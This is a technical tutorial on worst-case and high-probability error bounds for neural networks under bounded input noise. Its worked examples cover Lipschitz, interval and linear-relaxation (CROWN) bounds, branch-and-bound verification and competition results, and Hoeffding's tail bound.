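# High-probability and worst-case error bounds for neural networks under bounded input noise

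## Bounded input noise and the two kinds of error bound

An error bound for a neural network is a limit on how far the network's output can move when its input is slightly wrong. Readings from a thermometer or a camera, for example, differ a little from the quantities they represent, and people who rely on the output need to know how much that difference can affect it. Error bounds usually take one of two forms. A worst-case bound holds for every error the input could contain, while a high-probability bound holds for all but a small share of them. The high-probability bound is often much smaller, but it requires some knowledge of how the errors arise.

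### The network, the input and the noise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Once trained, the network is a fixed function $f$ that always gives the same output for the same input. An error bound applies to that particular function, not to every network with the same design and training recipe. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed only the random seed. Their accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verification program on 100 test images, with five minutes for each proof, to show that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel could alter the predicted digit. The program succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with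 a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on clean data may therefore need quite different bounds.

Write the clean input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the noise as $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n)$, so that the network receives $x + \eta$. The noise is bounded when no coordinate moves by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the noise radius:

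$$|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The permitted noise fills a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, which the research literature calls an $\ell_\infty$ ball or max-norm ball.

Such limits are common in practice. A manufacturer may guarantee a temperature sensor to within half a degree, which gives a noise radius of half a degree. Digital images contain bounded noise from quantisation, the rounding of a continuous brightness to one of a finite set of levels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards all information below 1/255 of the brightness range. If the camera rounds to the nearest level, the error is at most half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for bounding the effect of random noise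 on a network, gives input preprocessing and background noise from the environment as further sources of noise.

The normal distribution does not fit this definition because it has no finite limits. A common remedy is to set the limits at three standard deviations either side of the mean, a range that contains 99.73% of the distribution. This works tolerably for a single measurement, but with 784 independent inputs, at least one falls outside the limits in about 88% of draws. A bound that assumes every input stays within them would therefore not apply to most draws.

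### For every noise vector, or for most draws

For a network with a single number as its output, the output error is

$$\Delta(\eta) = f(x + \eta) - f(x).$$

The output error compares the network's outputs on the clean and noisy inputs, so it is zero if the network gives the same wrong answer on both. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also study robustness, but they look for an upper bound on the mean squared error against the correct answers that holds with a stated probability. That error includes both the effect of the noise and mistakes the network would have made without it.

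A worst-case bound is a number $B$ such that

$$\text{for every } \eta \text{ with } |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon: \quad |\Delta(\eta)| \le B.$$

A high-probability bound is a number $T$ such that, when $\eta$ comes from a stated distribution $D$ over the same box,

$$\Pr_{\eta \sim D}\big(|\Delta(\eta)| > T\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability, for instance 0.001. The first definition requires only the radius, and its bound $B$ holds even if an opponent who knows the network and the input chooses $\eta$ after seeing $B$. The second definition, the only one that uses $D$, also fixes $T$ first, but $\eta$ is then drawn at random, and the error may exceed $T$ in up to a fraction $\delta$ of draws. The definition does not identify those draws in advance or limit how far their errors exceed $T$, although any worst-case bound still applies to them.

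The probability in the second formula is taken over the noise alone, with $x$ fixed. A failure probability of 0.001 therefore describes repeated noise on one image and does not directly measure the share of images that a network handles badly. Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets the corresponding probability for classifiers as the long-run proportion of independently generated disturbances that leave the prediction unchanged. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations".

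Any worst-case bound is also a high-probability bound, for every distribution on the box and with $\delta = 0$. The converse is false, and an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests how large the gap can be. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave little protection against this worst-case noise. The error rate was 86.2% when the training noise moved each pixel up or down by the full radius at random, and 90.4% when it was uniform within the radius.

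### A linear output with 784 inputs

A small example makes the definitions concrete. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a linear output, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant $b$, in which every weight is 0.01:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{784} 0.01\, x_i, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

The clean input and the constant cancel from the output error, which leaves $\Delta(\eta) = 0.01\,(\eta_1 + \dots + \eta_{784})$. The sum is largest when every pixel moves up by 0.1, and the worst case is

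$$784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.784.$$

No smaller worst-case bound exists, because that noise vector lies inside the box and produces exactly this error. If the weights had mixed signs, the worst noise would push each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sizes of the weights would add up in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general result that, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output can move by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed radius and average weight size, the largest possible error therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For 8-bit rounding alone, with a radius of 1/510, the output in this example could move by at most 0.015.

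The figure 0.01 is the sensitivity coefficient of each input, meaning how much the output can change per unit change in that input alone. The term comes from measurement science. *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses it for the partial derivatives of a result with respect to its inputs, evaluated at their estimated values. For a linear output, the derivative is the same everywhere. For a network, it can change within the noise box, so the derivative at the clean input may be a poor guide to the effect of noise. For example, the function $\max(0, u)$, a standard building block of networks, has derivative zero at $u = -0.05$, yet noise of 0.1 can raise its output from 0 to 0.05. To support a guarantee, a sensitivity coefficient must hold over the whole box, which for this function requires a value of 1.

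One line of arithmetic gives the worst-case error for a single linear output. A real network applies many nonlinear steps to its input, and finding its exact worst case can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, so practical methods usually compute an upper bound somewhat above the exact value.

### From output error to an unchanged classification

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Whether a score moves by 0.3 matters little in itself; what matters is whether a rival overtakes. The margin measures the distance to that event. If $c$ is the class the network predicts on the clean input and $t$ is a rival, the margin is

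$$g_t(x) = f_c(x) - f_t(x).$$

The prediction stays the same under noise as long as the margin $g_t(x + \eta)$ is positive for every other class $t$. Since each margin is a single number computed from the input, both kinds of bound apply to it directly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes the margins the network's outputs by adding a final linear layer that computes the score differences.

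Suppose the clean margin against a rival is 0.9 and the margin behaves like the linear output above. The noise can lower the margin by at most 0.784, so it stays at or above 0.116 and the rival cannot win. If no other rival can win either, the classification cannot change. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states the condition with the sign reversed. It subtracts the true class's score from the rival's, takes the largest value of this difference over the box, and certifies the input if that value is negative for every rival.

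If the clean margin is instead 0.5, some noise within the radius flips the classification, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. A high-probability bound can still limit how often this happens. If the margin's output error exceeds some $T$ below 0.5 with probability at most $\delta$, the rival wins in at most a fraction $\delta$ of draws. *PROVEN* addresses this situation, which is not unusual. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) notes that, for random inputs, requiring a guarantee without exceptions is often too strict.

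With several rival classes, the overall failure probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities against each rival. In classifying ten digits, the true class has nine rivals, so a failure probability of 0.001 against each gives at most 0.009 overall. Worst-case bounds do not require this sum, because nine statements that each hold for every $\eta$ also hold together. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts a tie between the true class and a rival as a failure, while the 2020 paper counts it as a success. Keeping the bound strictly below the clean margin satisfies both conventions.

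Bounding the margin directly can give a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the predicted class has weights of 0.03 and the rival has weights of 0.02, again with 784 inputs and a radius of 0.1. The margin then has weights of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so it can fall by at most 0.784. Bounding the scores separately allows the first to fall by 2.352 and the second to rise by 1.568, which gives a bound of 3.92, five times as large. These two changes cannot happen together, because any noise that lowers the first score also lowers the second.

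### Three noise laws with the same radius

A high-probability bound requires a noise distribution, which the radius does not determine. The bound depends mostly on two properties of that distribution, variance and independence. Variance is the average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean, and it measures the typical size of a deviation, not the largest possible one. The coordinates of the noise are independent when knowing the errors in some of them gives no information about the errors in the rest.

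The table compares three laws for a single coordinate. Each has an average of zero and stays within the same radius.

| Noise law | What happens to one coordinate | Variance | Variance at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | It moves by any amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, all equally likely | $\varepsilon^2/3$ | 0.0033 |
| Random sign | It moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, on a fair coin toss | $\varepsilon^2$ | 0.01 |
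| Rare corruption | With probability $p$ it moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, equally often; otherwise it stays put | $p\varepsilon^2$ | 0.0001 for $p = 0.01$ |

Uniform noise is the usual model of rounding error, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses it for quantised images. It is also a conventional choice when little is known about the noise beyond its limits. NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* calls it a reasonable default in that case, and suggests a triangular or normal distribution when values near the centre are known to be more likely. Because the default reflects a lack of information, a sensor's actual noise may not be uniform.

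Random-sign noise has the largest variance of any distribution on the same interval. Rare corruption resembles the effect of a few faulty pixels in a camera. At $p = 0.01$, it typically alters about eight of the 784 inputs. Setting $p = 1$ turns it into random-sign noise, and $p = 1/3$ gives it the same variance as uniform noise.

The effect of random noise on real networks depends on the noise distribution as well as the radius. Weng and colleagues applied uniform and random-sign noise to 100 correctly classified images, with at most 300,000 random draws. For one small MNIST network and a radius of a quarter of the pixel range, uniform noise changed the classification of 25% of the images and random-sign noise changed 72%. Across eight MNIST networks at two radii, random-sign noise changed more classifications in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons and tied in the other. These are success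 rates for a search over many draws, so they overstate how often a single draw changes a classification.

For the linear example, the worst case is 0.784 under all three laws, since each allows the errors in all coordinates to push the output in the same direction. This almost never happens when the coordinates are independent. With two inputs and random-sign noise, one input moves up and the other down half the time, and the errors cancel completely. With 784 inputs, the chance that every pixel moves up together is about 1 in $10^{236}$. Typical noise moves the output far less than 0.784 because independent errors partly cancel. Tail bounds, which are upper limits on the probability that a random quantity exceeds a given value, can quantify how much less for a given failure probability.

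The errors cancel only if they are independent and the weights are spread over many inputs. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.1 stays within the radius and produces the full error of 0.784. Franceschi and colleagues proved that random noise must typically be much larger than worst-case noise to change the decision of a linear classifier with many inputs. This advantage disappears when the classifier uses only one input, because there are no other errors to offset that input's error.

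## How a worst-case bound is computed

For a linear output, a worst-case bound follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the size of a sum of products. Applied to weights $w_i$ and noise $\eta_i$, it gives

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \eta_i\Big| \;\le\; \max_i |\eta_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The bound is exact, because the worst noise described above reaches it. For the example with 784 inputs, it is again 0.784. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same step works for other limits on the noise. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the Euclidean length of the weight vector replaces the sum of absolute weights. The weight vector's length is 0.28 in the example, so noise of length 0.1 moves the output by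 at most 0.028.

A nonlinear network has no single set of weights to put into this formula. Lipschitz constants, interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are three common ways to get a substitute. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much their bounds differ.

### A network with two inputs

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. Each hidden unit applies the function $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), to a weighted sum $z$:

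$$p_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \quad p_2 = -3x_1 + 4x_2, \quad a_i = \max(0, p_i),$$
$$q_1 = 4a_1 - 2a_2, \quad q_2 = 2a_1 + a_2, \quad c_i = \max(0, q_i),$$
$$f = -2c_1 + c_2.$$

The clean input is $(0, 1)$, where the output is 6. The noise radius is 2, so $x_1$ lies between −2 and 2 and $x_2$ between −1 and 3.

### Lipschitz constants

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the corresponding inputs. The constants of composed functions multiply, so the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. A ReLU has constant 1. A linear layer's constant depends on the measure of distance. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, Hölder's inequality gives a constant equal to the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix.

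In the example these sums are 7, 6 and 3, and their product is 126, so a radius of 2 gives a bound of 252 on the output error. With Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the three norms is about 52.8, and the corners of the box lie 2.83 from its centre, which gives a bound of 149, compared with a true largest error of 39.

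The product is so large because each factor is the most that its layer can amplify a change, and a change rarely reaches every layer in the direction that layer amplifies most. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the steepest slope of this network anywhere in the box is 41, about a third of 126.

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls the product of layer constants "overly pessimistic" for ordinarily trained networks. Its advantage is that it takes little computation, since the same constant applies to every input and each new input requires only one run of the network to obtain its margin. For this reason, some researchers build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce large margins within that limit.

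### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. To find the lower limit, it does the reverse.

In the example, $p_1$ lies in $[-5, 7]$ and $p_2$ in $[-10, 18]$. The ReLUs set negative values to zero, so $a_1$ lies in $[0, 7]$ and $a_2$ in $[0, 18]$. The second layer gives $[-36, 28]$ for $q_1$ and $[0, 32]$ for $q_2$, and the output range is $[-56, 32]$.

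The lower limit of −56 cannot be reached, because it requires both $c_1 = 28$, which happens only if $a_1 = 7$, and $c_2 = 0$, which happens only if $a_1 = 0$. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each unit but not the relations between units, so it can overestimate the output range, and the overestimate tends to grow with depth.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves some of those relations by enclosing the network between two linear functions of the input. The work lies in the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns zero. Either way it is already linear over the box. If $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

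$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope $\alpha$ is a free parameter.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and works back to the input. At each unstable ReLU it chooses a line according to the sign of the coefficient in front. For a lower bound on the output, a negative coefficient calls for the upper line and a positive coefficient for the lower line. Marzari and colleagues carry this out with the interval limits above and $\alpha = 0$:

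1. In $f = -2c_1 + c_2$, the range of $q_2$ has no negative part, so $c_2 = q_2$. The other ReLU is unstable and has a negative coefficient. Its upper line is $0.4375\,q_1 + 15.75$, which gives $f \ge -0.875\,q_1 + q_2 - 31.5$.
2. Writing $q_1$ and $q_2$ in terms of the first layer gives $f \ge -1.5\,a_1 + 2.75\,a_2 - 31.5$.
3. Both ReLUs in the first layer are unstable. The negative coefficient of $a_1$ calls for its upper line, $0.583\,p_1 + 2.917$, and the positive coefficient of $a_2$ calls for its lower line, which is zero. The result is $f \ge -0.875\,p_1 - 35.875$.
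4. Writing $p_1$ in terms of the input gives

$$f(x) \;\ge\; -1.75\,x_1 - 0.875\,x_2 - 35.875.$$

This is a linear function, so Hölder's inequality applies. Its value at the clean input is −36.75, and the noise can lower it by at most $2 \times (1.75 + 0.875) = 5.25$, which gives a lower bound of −42. The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives an upper bound of 24.3.

The table compares the results. Its last column gives the largest distance from the clean output of 6.

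| Method | Output range | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz product, largest coordinate change | −246 to 258 | 252 |
| Lipschitz product, Euclidean distance | −143 to 155 | 149 |
| Interval arithmetic | −56 to 32 | 62 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | −42 to 24.3 | 48 |
| Exact | −33 to 18.9 | 39 |

The quality of a linear relaxation depends partly on the slope chosen for the lower line. Song and colleagues describe a version that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which saves computation because both bounds share their coefficients. In this example it would lower the bound from −42 to −56.2, slightly worse than interval arithmetic. A slope of 0.08 for the second ReLU would instead raise the bound to −40.7. Current programs search for good slopes automatically, a refinement called α-CROWN.

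The ranges of the intermediate units matter even more here. Interval arithmetic gives 28 as the upper limit of $q_1$, but the largest value $q_1$ can take is 22. Using 22 in the first step would raise the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.6. Marzari and colleagues seek this tighter bound by estimating the intermediate ranges from random samples, so the result holds with a stated level of confidence rather than with certainty.

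### Two reasons for a large bound

CROWN gives a bound of 48. The network can produce an error of up to 39, and the remaining 9 is relaxation slack from the enclosing lines.

The error of 39 occurs at the input $(2, 1.5)$, where the output is −33. This point lies partway along an edge of the box, whereas a linear output would reach its worst case at a corner. Testing only the corners would miss this error, because the outputs there are −18, −12, 2 and 18. Such an error may be improbable. If the noise is uniform over the box, the output falls below −30 in only about 0.4% of draws. Random-sign noise always lands on a corner, so under it the output never falls below −18.

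By contrast, knowing how likely each input is cannot remove the slack, because no input in the box produces −42. In the linear lower bound, noise affects only the terms in $x_1$ and $x_2$, which account for 5.25 of the distance. Even if the noise cancelled completely, the function would still give −36.75, although the network's output at that point is 6. A high-probability bound built on this function can therefore improve only slightly on −42, however favourable the noise distribution.

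Randomness in the noise helps only with the first cause. Reducing the second requires a tighter enclosure or a smaller box. If the radius is 0.2 instead of 2, and the range of $q_1$ is also found by carrying coefficients back to the input, no ReLU in the example is unstable. The network then equals $x_1 + 6x_2$ throughout the box, and the linear method gives the exact worst-case error of 1.4, while interval arithmetic still gives 5.

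### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, as either passing its input on or returning zero, the network is linear. The example has three unstable ReLUs, so there are at most eight combinations of states. One can solve a linear optimisation problem for each combination and take the worst result. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there can be up to $2^k$ combinations, which is more than a million for $k = 20$.

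Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth for every network. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of famously difficult problems, including the satisfiability of logical formulas. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that shows the connection. Take a formula made of $m$ clauses, each of which lists three conditions and requires at least one of them to hold. Each input between 0 and 1 represents a true-or-false variable, and four ReLUs represent each clause. The largest output of the network over the box is then exactly

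$$\frac{m - u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of the variables leaves unsatisfied. Anyone who could compute the maximum would know whether the whole formula can be satisfied.

Networks like this one have carefully aligned weights, but Soltanalian proved that exact verification can remain hard even after small random changes to the weights. In his model, an opponent chooses a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise, followed by clipping and rounding. No verifier that is always correct can have an expected running time that grows only polynomially for every such network, unless all problems in the class NP have fast randomised algorithms, which most complexity theorists doubt. The result already holds for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$,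 about 0.0005. By contrast, random perturbation of the data helps to explain why the simplex method for linear optimisation runs fast in practice despite its bad worst cases.

The proof starts from formulas that either are satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The network's maximum is then at least $m/60$ from the threshold being tested. The combined effect of the weight noise grows more slowly with $m$ than this distance does, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$.

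The theorem concerns the hardest networks an adversary can choose, and Soltanalian notes that it does not predict running times on trained networks. It also does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs or few unstable ReLUs. Its noise is applied to the weights while the input box stays fixed, so it implies nothing about the gain from random input noise.

### Branch and bound

Practical programs look for exact answers by branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a program that divides the problem into parts, either by cutting up the input box or by fixing the state of an unstable ReLU, and computes a linear relaxation for each part. It stops when every part satisfies the property being checked or when one part yields a counterexample. For a classifier, the property is that the margin stays positive, so the program needs only the sign of the minimum margin.

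In the two-input example, one can split on the sign of $q_1$. Where $q_1$ is negative, $c_1$ is zero and the output is at least 0, so this case needs no further splitting. Where $q_1$ is positive, the output equals $-6a_1 + 5a_2$, and a relaxation with a well-chosen slope gives a lower bound of −36.75. This one split removes more than half of the slack. Also splitting the other two ReLUs, and enforcing the resulting conditions on the input, gives the exact value of −33.

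Plain bound propagation can lose those conditions. Suppose the program splits on $p_2$ first and considers the part where $p_2 \le 0$. The output there is $-6a_1$, but plain bound propagation still works over the whole box, including the corner $(2, 3)$, where $p_2$ is 6, so it returns −42 again. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, uses the condition by adding a multiple of $p_2$ to the linear function. Adding $0.875\,p_2$ cannot raise the function where $p_2 \le 0$, so the bound remains valid. It also changes the coefficients, which raises the minimum over the box to −36.75.

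A relaxation gives a lower bound on the true minimum, and the network's output at any allowed input gives an upper bound. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens both bounds until they agree to within a chosen tolerance. To tighten the upper bound, it finds inputs with low outputs by solving an optimisation problem that represents each ReLU exactly. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the resulting upper bounds were much closer to the true minimum than those from projected gradient descent, a standard search for adversarial examples.

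### What verifiers can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests such programs every year on a shared set of tasks, each with a time limit, often a few minutes or less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen programs on 3,373 main-track tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Le and Cao note that it also won every year from 2021 to 2025. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

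*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of tasks in the main track. A year later, the track had 24. Because the tasks change, the share solved does not measure progress from one year to the next.

Results from a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple suggest how much branching contributes. SuperSimple applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, and it found 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some sets of tasks leave out images that plain CROWN can certify. In one such set, drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple proved none of the 200 tasks and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

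The number of weights alone is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. The largest network in the main track has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, but some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, a type of network with more complicated nonlinear steps, have fewer than 80,000 weights each, and their tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, and on 14% of the images for the worst network. This training also lowers accuracy. At a radius of 2/255, the best of these networks on CIFAR-10 classified 83.5% of clean images correctly and was proven robust on 66.0%. At 8/255, the corresponding network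 reached 57.2% and 35.5%.

For ordinarily trained networks, the share of images with a proof can fall sharply over a narrow range of radii. In Le and Cao's experiment on MNIST, the average share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proved result very close to the threshold may depend on the software and hardware that run the network. The competition's records also include wrong answers or missing counterexamples, with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, another leading program.

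A verifier can leave a task unproved because its bound is loose or because the network fails on an allowed input, and the competition results sometimes show which. In one set of 180 tasks, which uses fully connected networks on MNIST and two collections of colour images, α,β-CROWN proved 25, found counterexamples for 127 and left 28 open. No verifier could give a worst-case guarantee for the 127, because each has an input that violates it.

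## Turning ranges and variances into a tail bound

The worst-case bound of 0.784 for the linear output with 784 inputs is exact, so a smaller threshold has to use the distribution of the noise. A tail bound gives such a threshold from a few facts about the noise in each input, such as its range or variance.

Write the output error of a linear output as

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \eta_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of input $i$ and also its sensitivity coefficient. The noise in each coordinate stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero, has mean zero and is independent of the noise in the other coordinates. The aim is to find a threshold $T$ with $\Pr(S > T) \le \delta$.

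This one-sided bound limits only upward errors. Applying the same argument to $-S$ limits downward errors, and allowing each side a failure probability of $\delta/2$ gives a bound on $|S|$. A classifier needs only one side, because its prediction can change only if the margin falls. The numbers below are one-sided and use $\delta = 10^{-4}$, so $\ln(1/\delta) \approx 9.21$.

### Chernoff's method

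The starting point is Markov's inequality. If a random quantity $W$ is never negative, then

$$\Pr(W \ge w) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[W]}{w} \quad \text{for every } w > 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the noise. The draws with $W \ge w$ contribute at least $w \Pr(W \ge w)$ to the average, and the other draws cannot reduce it.

Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative variable, but $S$ can be negative. One remedy is to apply it to $S^2$, which gives Chebyshev's inequality. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the resulting threshold is 100 standard deviations. For the running example with uniform noise, that is 1.62, about twice the worst case.

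Chernoff's method uses an exponential instead of a square, because an exponential grows much faster and so gives far more weight to large errors. Herman Chernoff described the method in 1952 and credited it to Herman Rubin. Sergei Bernstein had already used the idea in the 1920s. It has four steps:

1. **Exponentiate.** Choose a number $\lambda > 0$. Since $e^{\lambda s}$ increases with $s$, the event $S \ge t$ is the same as the event $e^{\lambda S} \ge e^{\lambda t}$.
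2. **Apply Markov's inequality** to $e^{\lambda S}$, which is always positive:

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda t}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big].$$

3. **Factor.** The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda a_i \eta_i}\big].$$

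4. **Optimise.** The inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, so choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest.

Each factor in the third step is a moment generating function, the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ as a function of $\lambda$. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds both follow these steps. To limit each factor, Hoeffding's uses only the range of the noise, while Bernstein's also uses its variance.

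### Hoeffding's bound

Let $X = a_i \eta_i$ be the contribution of one input. It lies between $-c$ and $c$, where $c = \varepsilon |a_i|$. The graph of the exponential function curves upwards, so between these limits it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$e^{\lambda x} \;\le\; \cosh(\lambda c) + \frac{x}{c}\,\sinh(\lambda c), \qquad -c \le x \le c.$$

Here $\cosh(u) = (e^u + e^{-u})/2$ and $\sinh(u) = (e^u - e^{-u})/2$. Because $X$ has mean zero, averaging over the noise removes the last term, so each factor is at most $\cosh(\lambda c)$. Random-sign noise reaches this value, so it is the worst mean-zero noise within the radius for Chernoff's method.

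The next inequality is $\cosh(u) \le e^{u^2/2}$. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves it by comparing the two power series. The coefficient of $u^{2k}$ is $1/(2k)!$ on the left and $1/(2^k k!)$ on the right, and $(2k)!$ is never smaller than $2^k k!$. Multiplying the factors together gives

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\lambda t + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 \varepsilon^2 \|a\|_2^2\Big), \qquad \|a\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

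The exponent is smallest at $\lambda = t / (\varepsilon^2 \|a\|_2^2)$, which gives

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2\varepsilon^2 \|a\|_2^2}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives Hoeffding's bound:

$$T_{\text{Hoeffding}} = \varepsilon\, \|a\|_2 \sqrt{2 \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

In the running example, $\|a\|_2 = 0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$ and the square-root factor is 4.29, so the threshold is $0.1 \times 0.28 \times 4.29 = 0.120$, less than a sixth of the worst case.

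Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived some bounds from the ranges and the mean alone, and others from the mean and the variance. The bound above uses only the ranges and the mean, so it holds for any mean-zero noise within the radius, including uniform noise, random-sign noise and rare corruption, even if the distribution differs from one input to the next. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (2025) explains that one of Hoeffding's theorems becomes a Chernoff bound when each variable is either 0 or 1, so both names sometimes refer to the same result.

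If the noise does not have mean zero, the inequality bounds how far $S$ is from its mean, so the mean has to be added to the threshold. For example, a camera that reads every pixel 0.01 too bright on average shifts the output by $784 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.078$. Averaging over many pixels does not reduce this shift.

### Where the gain comes from

The worst-case bound is $\varepsilon \|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hoeffding's bound replaces this sum with the square root of the sum of squared weights, multiplied by $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. With $n$ equal weights, the sum grows in proportion to $n$ and the root in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so for 784 inputs the root is 28 times smaller. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$ the multiplier is 4.29, which makes Hoeffding's bound about 6.5 times smaller than the worst-case bound.

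With unequal weights, the gain depends on the effective number of inputs,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|a\|_1^2}{\|a\|_2^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one input matters. The worst case divided by Hoeffding's bound is exactly

$$\frac{\varepsilon \|a\|_1}{T_{\text{Hoeffding}}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{2\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

Suppose half the weights in the example were zero and the other half 0.02. The worst case would still be 0.784, but the effective number of inputs would fall to 392 and Hoeffding's bound would rise to 0.170. If the same total weight were split equally among ten pixels, Hoeffding's bound would be 1.06, which is useless because it exceeds the worst case. At this $\delta$, Hoeffding's bound improves on the worst case only if the effective number of inputs exceeds $2\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 18.4.

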